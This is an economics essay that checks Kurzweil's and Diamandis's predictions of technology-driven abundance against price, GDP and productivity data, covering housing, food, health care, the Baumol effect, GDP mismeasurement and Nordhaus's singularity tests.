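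Doyne Farmer and François Lafond assembled data on 66 technologies for *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) and set aside 13 that showed no clear improvement. Among the rest, many chemicals improved by a few per cent a year and electronics by tens of per cent. Each technology tended to keep its own pace, so a good forecast for solar panels starts from their own history rather than that of computers. In a 2022 paper in the journal *Joule*, Farmer and three other colleagues found that solar power, wind power and batteries had been getting cheaper by around 10 per cent a year for decades, while coal, oil and gas cost about the same as a century ago after inflation. Even these samples probably overstate how fast technologies improve in general, because people keep long price records mainly for things that improve.

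### The 2016 forecast at its halfway point

In July 2016 Diamandis published *Why the Cost of Living Is Poised to Plummet in the Next 20 Years* on Singularity Hub, the school's website. He went through the main items in a household budget and predicted that technology would push the cost of each towards zero over that period, half of which has now passed.

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026) for October and the agency's figures for October 2012, the year *Abundance* came out, and October 2016. The last column removes general inflation, which is fairer to Diamandis because he was predicting the effects of technology, not of central bank policy.

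| US consumer prices | Since October 2012 | Since October 2016 | Since October 2016, relative to all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | +46% | +40% | 0 |
| Food | +50% | +42% | +2% |
| Rent | +72% | +50% | +8% |
| Medical services | +48% | +31% | −6% |
| Transport services | +70% | +56% | +11% |
| Electricity | +58% | +49% | +7% |
| Clothing | +5% | +6% | −24% |

Diamandis expected 3D printing to make housing cheaper to build, and self-driving cars and virtual reality to let people live further from expensive city centres. Many people did start working from home, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and rents still rose faster than other prices.

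**Transport.** He expected driverless taxis to be several times cheaper than owning a car. The taxis now exist, though many people in 2016 doubted that they would. But in San Francisco in 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that a ride with Waymo, which has no driver to pay, cost about $20 on average, while a ride with Uber cost less than $16. The price of car insurance has risen by 72 per cent since 2016.

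**Food.** Food has kept pace with general inflation. Diamandis was counting on vertical farms, which grow crops indoors in stacked trays.

**Health care.** Medical services have become cheaper relative to other things since 2016, but by only 6 per cent in a decade. This is still the best result for Diamandis among the main services. Since 2012, their prices have risen slightly faster than other prices. Hospital services alone are up 83 per cent since 2012, while the cost of reading a genome has fallen by more than 90 per cent.

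**Education.** Free online courses are plentiful, as he said they would be, but colleges have not cut their fees to match. Tuition rose 4 per cent in the year to September 2026, against 3.7 per cent for prices in general, according to the US Inflation Calculator (2026). From 2021 until then, it had risen more slowly than inflation. Tuition, school fees and childcare now cost nine times what they did in the early 1980s, while prices overall have slightly more than tripled, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for wage earners.

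Clothing, which Kurzweil named in Barcelona, did get much cheaper in real terms. But cheap labour abroad and freer trade did more to lower prices than computing did, since workers still guide most garments through sewing machines by hand.

Electronics prices have fallen much more slowly than the price of computing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) puts computers and related devices at 35.3 in March 2026, compared with 100 in December 2007. That is a fall of 5.5 per cent a year, even after the agency's adjustments for improvements in quality. If prices had halved every year, the index would have been 0.0003. The price of a laptop also covers its screen, battery and case, as well as assembly, delivery and the brand. Prices of video and audio equipment fell slightly faster, by two thirds between the end of 2009 and February 2026.

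Even these prices have risen lately. Computer prices rose 4.6 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026, during the shortage of memory chips. Smartphone prices rose 1.4 per cent in October, the largest monthly increase the Bureau of Labor Statistics has recorded in that series. Television prices, which fell 21.7 per cent in the year to October 2016, rose 3.3 per cent in October 2026 alone.

Rent, transport and electricity have all become more expensive in real terms. Diamandis can fairly say that his deadline is 2036 and that exponential change looks slow at first, but prices should already be falling, if only slowly.

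### Vertical farms, printed houses and simulated patients

Kurzweil's 2024 book makes nearer-term predictions. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he expects that by the late 2020s vertical farming will make food prices plummet and 3D printing will end housing shortages. In the 2030s, he writes, it will be fairly cheap to live at a level people now consider luxurious.

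The farming forecast has gone badly. AeroFarms, an American pioneer of vertical farming, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Bowery Farming, which investors had valued at $2.3 billion, closed in 2024. Plenty, which had raised nearly $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and emerged with a focus on strawberries.

These companies paid for light that other farmers get free, and better software can't remove that cost. A kilogram of wheat holds about 4.5 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy. Plants can store at most about a tenth of the light energy they receive from lamps, and good LEDs turn about two thirds of their electricity into light, so growing that kilogram takes nearly 70 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $7, while wheat usually sells for 20 to 30 cents a kilogram. Even if electricity became 90 per cent cheaper, the lighting alone would cost more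 than the wheat sells for. Vertical farms mostly grow salad because lettuce, which is largely water, needs much less energy.

ICON, a Texas company, printed the walls of 100 homes near Austin with the builder Lennar, and most sold for over $400,000, much like other new houses nearby. The printed walls replace the frame. In the US National Association of Home Builders' cost survey for 2024, framing made up about 17 per cent of construction costs, and construction about 64 per cent of the sale price. A builder who got the frame for nothing could therefore sell the house for about 11 per cent less. The plumbing, wiring, roof, kitchen, land and permits would cost the same.

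In medicine, Kurzweil expects computer simulations of the body to replace clinical trials. Econlib, which excerpts his 2024 essay on the subject from The Economist, finds his general case persuasive but objects that he ignores the Food and Drug Administration's power to decide which drugs Americans may have. A reader who had practised medicine for many years replied that the agency usually takes about ten months to review a drug, and that without the later trials he would not know what dose to give or whether the drug worked better than existing ones. If the reader is right, looser regulation would help less than Econlib hopes. Researchers would first need trials to show that a simulation predicts what happens in patients. New medical technologies also do not reliably save money. Katie Hafner, reviewing Diamandis and Kotler's 2020 book for Undark in *Book Review*, found "scant evidence, if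 any" for their claim that more technology lowers the cost of health care.

### Why the saving is so small

Suppose a household spends a tenth of its budget on digital goods, and they all become free overnight. Buying the same things now costs 10 per cent less, and cheaper computing cannot directly lower the bill any further. If the prices of everything else rise by 3 per cent a year, the bill will return to its original level in less than four years.

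A tenth is a generous estimate of the digital share of consumer spending. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' weights for September 2026, telephones, internet access, computers, software, and video and audio together make up about 4 per cent, while shelter makes up 35 per cent and food 13 per cent. Kurzweil predicted in 2007 that information technology would be most of the economy in the 2020s. Businesses also buy a great deal of computing, which consumers pay for indirectly in the price of other goods, but information technology is still far from most of the economy. Unless people buy enough extra to make up for falling prices, the digital share of their spending also shrinks, so each further halving in price saves them less.

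The reasons other prices stay high vary from good to good. Housing is expensive largely because of land. *No Price Like Home* (2017), by Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger, attributes about 80 per cent of the rise in real house prices across 14 rich countries since the Second World War to land prices. Nobody can manufacture more land in central London, and if technology makes people richer, they can bid more for it. Planning rules make the shortage worse by limiting how many homes can share a plot.

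Labour and regulation help keep rooftop solar power expensive in America, even though the price of panels has collapsed. A household pays around $3 per watt for an installed system, many times the factory price of the panels. Most of the money goes on installers, permits, sales and other equipment, so free panels would make little difference to the bill.

The prices of teaching, nursing and childcare rise because wages in these jobs have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity grows faster, as the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, but musicians' wages have to keep up with factory wages, or musicians would take other jobs. The labour cost of each unit is the hourly wage divided by the number of units a worker produces in an hour. If everyone's wages and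 factory workers' productivity rise by 3 per cent a year, while teachers' productivity stays the same, the labour cost of a factory good does not change but that of an hour's teaching rises by 3 per cent a year. This is the Baumol effect, and it goes against Kurzweil's premise, because faster progress in one part of the economy makes the slow part relatively more expensive. People do not become poorer, since their wages rise too, but the productivity growth that makes computing cheaper can also make childcare more expensive.

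### Robots and the other nine tenths

Kurzweil replies that the slow part of the economy is slow only because people still do the work. In the Economist essay, he argues that the costs of almost all goods come from energy, labour and raw materials, and that AI will greatly reduce all three. Robots would build the house, mine the ore for its pipes and make more robots. Inside Higher Ed's review of *Abundance* had left the matter open, saying that medicine, farming and education would follow computing only as far as they became like digital technologies. Capable robots would make physical work resemble digital technologies too.

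This argument is much better than the one about information. It answers the Baumol effect directly, because a robot nurse doesn't need a raise to keep it from leaving for a better-paid job. It also applies well to food, because American farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food, and much of the rest pays people to process, transport, cook and sell it. It applies less well to housing. If robots halved the cost of everything except shelter, and rents stayed the same, the typical basket would cost about a third less. That would be an enormous gain, but families who struggle with rent would still owe the same amount.

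On the evidence of 2026, AI is starting to remove skilled labour from some tasks but has not yet lowered the prices people pay. Diamandis lists recent results in the August essay where he endorsed the call to "prove out the abundance thesis". The AI model Claude took 25 minutes to analyse raw data from a laboratory instrument that identifies molecules, a job that takes a contract laboratory days. AI-designed proteins bound to their targets 22 to 35 per cent of the time, against 10 to 15 per cent for human designs. These advances should make it cheaper to find a drug, although testing a drug on patients costs much more than finding one. The price of services other than energy, which include rent, rose at an annual rate of about 3.5 per cent between March and October.

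As examples of success, Diamandis wants to see a cancer diagnosis in minutes, a free tutor for every child, a $400,000 house printed for $80,000, and an electricity bill cut in half because AI runs the grid better. The tutor is the closest to being achieved, since teaching material is information and a language model can already explain algebra for very little, though parents also pay schools to look after their children. The house would have to cost 80 per cent less, but even a free frame would save only about 11 per cent. Electricity bills are rising, and the data centres that run AI need a lot of power.

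Diamandis writes that 71 per cent of Americans oppose having a data centre in their community, and he attributes this to worries about affordability and wages rather than AI safety. He wants health care to become ten times cheaper and ten times better, and says the government must "get out of the way". This argument has some merit for drug approval and building permits, but it also implies that cheap computing will not lower these prices unless governments change the rules.

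## Whether falling prices make everyone richer

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that technology should make people richer by speeding up economic growth. He thought the American economy tended to grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, the rate he took to be the Federal Reserve's limit for growth without inflation, and he expected the underlying growth rate to double about every decade. He also predicted that recessions would be "shallow and short lived", and that share prices would triple if investors stopped projecting the future in straight lines.

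In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling (2005) calculated how incomes would rise if productivity growth doubled each decade. If productivity grew by 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow by 7 per cent a year in the next decade and 14 per cent in the one after. Average income per person would rise from $35,000 to over $250,000 by 2025, after inflation.

Growth did not accelerate. In January 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, checked the forecast in *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. It found that growth exceeded 3.5 per cent in only two years between 2002 and 2024, once in 2004 during the housing boom and again in 2021 during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession of 2008–09 was the deepest since the 1930s.

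Official data support this. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026) shows that annual growth peaked at 3.0 per cent between 2015 and 2019, reached 6.2 per cent in 2021, and has stayed between 2 and 3 per cent every year since. The average for 2002–24 is about 2.2 per cent. FAI's income figures are less reliable, because FAI compares $44,000 per person in 2005 with $70,000 today without adjusting for inflation. After that adjustment, output per person rose by about 30 per cent over those two decades, whereas Kling's extrapolation had it rising sevenfold.

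FAI noted that growth in 2025 had mostly exceeded 3.5 per cent. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that growth then fell to an annual rate of 0.2 per cent at the end of 2025 and rebounded to 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Growth in the two quarters in between was 2.5 and 2.2 per cent, according to BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), so the average for the year to September is 2.3 per cent. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites one forecast of 2.9 per cent growth in the current quarter.

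### What GDP leaves out

In his 2024 book, which FAI quotes at length, Kurzweil concedes that productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He thinks much of the missing growth happened but wasn't counted. In 1963 MIT paid $3.1 million (about $30 million in 2023 dollars) for the IBM 7094 computer he used as a student, and all of that counted as economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP.

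This is true of GDP in current dollars. But growth figures use real GDP. To calculate it, statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine twice as good at the same price counts as extra output. The adjustment may be too small. In 2001 Kurzweil cited an estimate by the economists Mark Bils and Peter Klenow that goods were improving by 1.5 per cent a year, when official inflation figures allowed for only 0.5 per cent.

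But a sensible adjustment would not value a phone's computing power at 1963 prices. If a phone has the power of 100,000 IBM 7094s at $30 million each, it would be worth $3 trillion, and ten phones would be worth about as much as America produces in a year. People would pay a great deal for their first computer and very little for the power of the hundred-thousandth. FAI considers the shrinking value of each further gain in computing a more natural explanation of the missing growth.

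Kurzweil has a better case on free services. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay, and GDP leaves it out. He estimated it for Facebook using a method from the writer Tim Worstall, which values users' time at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. He assumed that 72 per cent of America's 258 million adults spent 35 minutes a day on the site. That comes to about 40 billion hours a year, worth $287 billion. He put the value of all social media at over $1 trillion a year.

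The method measures what people give up rather than what they gain. Someone who turns down $20 of work to spend an hour on TikTok must value that hour at $20 or more, but has also given up $20, so only any value above $20 is surplus. Most users would also otherwise be watching television, not doing paid work.

Economists have since found better methods. In a 2019 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered people money to leave Facebook for a month and carried out the deal with some of them. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. For Kurzweil's number of users, that is roughly $85 billion to $110 billion a year. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues found that users wanted a mean of $180 to leave for four weeks, which implies about $400 billion a year. They also found that people who left became slightly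 happier, so the price people put on Facebook may overstate the good it does them.

Kurzweil's $287 billion falls between these estimates, so it is reasonable, but it explains very little of the missing growth. The sum was about 1.4 per cent of American GDP in 2020. Spread over the 16 years since Facebook's launch, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson and four colleagues used a more careful method and put Facebook's contribution at 0.05 to 0.11 points a year. Even $1 trillion for all social media would add only about 0.3 points a year.

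Search engines may matter more. In Brynjolfsson's surveys, the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without them for a year. Across 250 million adults, that comes to over $4 trillion, enough to add about a percentage point to annual growth over 20 years. But these answers were hypothetical, and few people can say what they would do without any search engine.

The strongest case for Kurzweil's view is Leonard Nakamura's *Evidence of Accelerating Mismeasurement of Growth and Inflation in the U.S.* (2020), a working paper from the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. Nakamura argues, from evidence he calls "very incomplete", that official figures may understate growth by 2 percentage points a year or more. Google and Facebook give their products away, so the national accounts record them mainly as a cost of advertising. Statisticians also measure much of health care and education by their inputs,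 so a better treatment can leave measured output unchanged.

If Nakamura is right, growth has averaged over 4 per cent since 2002 and Kurzweil's 3.5 per cent was too low. But GDP has always missed things, including much of the benefit of penicillin and free television, so growth before 2002 needs correcting too. Measurement error can hide an acceleration only if the error has grown, and Nakamura estimates that the error in annual growth has risen by close to 1 percentage point. Adding that to the measured 2.2 per cent gives about the growth rate of the 1990s, whereas Kurzweil expected growth to double and then double again. The economist Chad Syverson doubts even this smaller correction, because productivity slowed in dozens of countries and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology they made or used.

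Uncounted gains benefit poor people as well as rich ones, since everyone gets the same Google. But families can't pay rent with these gains, and governments can't tax them. Kling had hoped that fast growth would make America's debts trivial. FAI points out that this works only if the growth appears in taxable transactions. It suggests companies could turn consumer surplus into revenue by charging each customer the most they will pay. That would raise GDP and tax receipts by taking the gain away from consumers.

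### Whether people will buy enough extra computing

In 2005 the Australian economist John Quiggin considered how cheaper computing would affect growth in the whole economy, and he described two cases (*Singularity review repost*, 2012). In the first, computers keep doing much what they do now, at almost no cost. Spending on them dwindles, and the rest of the economy grows at its own slow pace. In the second, digital methods take over one activity after another, as they did with photography, and a growing part of the economy improves as fast as computing does.

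Which case applies depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If p is the price and ε the elasticity, the quantity bought is proportional to p^(−ε), and spending, which is price times quantity, is proportional to p^(1−ε). Suppose the price falls by 40 per cent a year, close to Kurzweil's rate:

| Elasticity | Quantity bought, per year | Spending, per year |
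|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +85% | +11% |
| 1.0 | +67% | 0 |
| 0.8 | +50% | −10% |

People buy far more computing in every row, but its share of their spending grows only in the first. In that row, if computing starts at 4 per cent of all spending and total spending grows by 4 per cent a year, computing still takes about 39 years to reach half the total.

Quiggin thought that steady growth of around 3 per cent required an elasticity very close to one, which would be a strange coincidence. He suggested this might happen because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing yields only steady progress. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was a little above one.

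The economist J. W. Mason objected, in comments below the post, that official data would show an elasticity near one whatever the true figure was. Suppose a million computers sell for $1,000 each in two successive years, and statisticians judge the second year's machines to be 10 per cent better. They record about 10 per cent more computing at a price about 10 per cent lower, which looks like an elasticity of one even though buyers have not changed their behaviour. For a real example, Mason used the stock of computers in America. Between 2001 and 2011 its value rose by 3 per cent and its quality-adjusted quantity by 133 per cent, which gives a measured elasticity of 1.04. The value of all business equipment and software rose by 39 per cent over the same years. Because the value of computers had fallen relative to that total, Mason concluded that the first case was more likely.

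His objection is sound, but his own evidence suggests a way to avoid the problem. Spending in dollars can be measured without adjusting for quality, so computing's share of spending is a better guide than the measured elasticity.

That share has been rising in the AI boom. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2023, mostly on data centres and their equipment. Brown attributes the strong third quarter of 2026 partly to the AI build-out and software. Mason wrote too early to settle the matter, because a new use for computing can reverse a falling share.

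However, the boom doesn't show that the elasticity is above one. Elasticity describes how buyers respond to a lower price, and in 2026 companies bought more even as memory chips became more expensive. They wanted more computing because AI had improved and because they expected customers to pay for it later. If those customers don't appear, the spending will fall again.

Quality adjustment also affects the latest growth figures. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had revised the prices they use to adjust for inflation. Part of the increase from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent therefore came from a new estimate of how much software a dollar buys.

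Quiggin reposted his review in October 2026, after reading a discussion between the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas about AI and growth. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he writes that his old analysis already covered the question. His subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away, which looks too cautious given what AI can now do in mathematics and programming. But the elasticity argument doesn't depend on that date. Very capable AI could still add little to growth if people soon had all of it they wanted.

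### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, whose long price series for computing and light appear above, turned the question into a set of tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he defines an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. His model divides the inputs to production into information capital, which improves quickly, and everything else, which he calls labour. With α as capital's share of income, output grows at the rate

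g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

where A is the productivity of capital, K its quantity and L labour. The outcome turns on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace labour with capital as capital gets cheaper. If it is below one, α shrinks towards zero and growth slows to the pace of labour. If it is above one, α rises towards one. The economy then consists of information capital making more information capital, and growth speeds up without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth exploded after about 70 years.

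Nordhaus ran one test on consumer demand and six on production, all with American data:

| Test | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that get cheaper take a larger share of consumer spending | Slightly smaller shares, across 89 categories since 1929 | Negative |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | About one | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
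| Capital's share of income is rising | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Yes, though the share of computers has fallen | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Uncounted gains in IT show up as faster productivity growth elsewhere | No broad rise | Negative |

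Nordhaus gets the dates by extending each trend until it reaches 80 per cent, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. The published version of his paper came out in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity* counts seven tests in that version and reports the same pattern, with five failures and two that point to a singularity at least a century away.

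By late 2025 workers' share of American business income had fallen to a record low of about 54 per cent, leaving about 46 per cent for capital. At Nordhaus's rate, capital's share would still take about 70 years to reach 80 per cent. Kurzweil could reply that this is the straight-line thinking he warns against. The reply has some merit, because Nordhaus's data end around 2015, before AI could do most office work, and the elasticity of substitution could rise as machines learn more jobs. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no singularity had begun by then, but weak evidence about the 2040s.

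Economists who have since studied AI disagree widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by a total of about 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over in that time, 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent. This method is standard, but his inputs came from studies of early chatbots, and AI can now do far more tasks than he allowed for.

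Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that growth could rise tenfold if AI could replace human labour broadly, because companies can copy AI workers much faster than people can raise children. They thought this plausible but did not claim high confidence. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had given the main counterargument in 2017, that growth is limited by essential tasks that are hard to improve, however good everything else becomes. Both groups treat growth as depending on how many tasks remain for people, and neither expects cheap computing alone to speed up the economy.

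### Who gets the gains

In Nordhaus's simulation, workers' share of income falls towards zero, yet their wages rise faster and faster, because they receive a tiny share of an enormous output. This holds as long as machines replace labour imperfectly. Where a machine does exactly the same job, the worker's wage falls with the price of the machine. Nineteenth-century businesses paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, until adding machines made the skill worthless.

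Falling prices help a household only if its income falls by less. If prices drop by 20 per cent and a family's earnings drop by 30 per cent, the family can buy 12.5 per cent less than before. Owners of shares gain from both lower prices and higher profits. Abundance therefore can't make everyone richer unless people without capital keep their wages or receive income from somewhere else.

Critics complain that Diamandis and Kotler pay too little attention to this kind of question. A reviewer of their 2020 book in Inside Higher Ed gives the example of childhood cancer. In 1970 it killed about 90 per cent of children with the disease; now about 12 per cent die within five years. Yet health care has grown to nearly a fifth of the American economy, and medical bills still ruin families. The reviewer concludes that politics and public funding will decide who benefits. He understates what technology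 did here, since a child's survival is worth more than any financial saving. But abundance in Diamandis's sense also requires the treatment to be cheap, and better medicine didn't make it cheap.

Kurzweil's answer to lost jobs is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. At the TED conference in 2018, he predicted that rich countries would have one by the early 2030s and the whole world by the end of that decade, and that people would live well on it. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his account of the missing growth. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year, and governments would have to raise the money by taxing incomes and sales, which GDP does count. If most of the gains from AI take the form of free services, there will be little extra to tax.

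Diamandis has put more weight on prices. In his 2016 forecast, he argued that people who fear automation overlook the falling cost of living. People who need less money, he reasoned, can manage with less work. But the cost of living has kept rising, so anyone who has lost a job to a machine still needs roughly the same income as before, adjusted for inflation.

Diamandis sounds more worried in his recent writing. In *AI Is Creating Two Different Futures for Young People* (31 October 2026), he describes a 22-year-old biology graduate who applied for 511 jobs. The grocery chain Whole Foods turned her down after an interview with a chatbot. He contrasts her with Padmanabhan Krishnamurthy, a 27-year-old engineer at the networking company Cisco. Cisco's president gave him unlimited use of AI to rewrite 98 per cent of the company's old code within two years, with a team of two. Diamandis writes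 that companies are automating "the bottom rungs of the career ladder" before anyone knows how newcomers will climb it, though he adds that AI isn't to blame for everything wrong with the job market.

He hopes his teenage sons will become entrepreneurs. Krishnamurthy was already an entrepreneur and joined Cisco when it bought a start-up he had co-founded. If his project succeeds, Cisco will have done with two people what Diamandis says would once have taken armies of engineers. Its shareholders will gain, and its customers may too if competition lowers prices, but the engineers it no longer needs to hire will have to find their income elsewhere.
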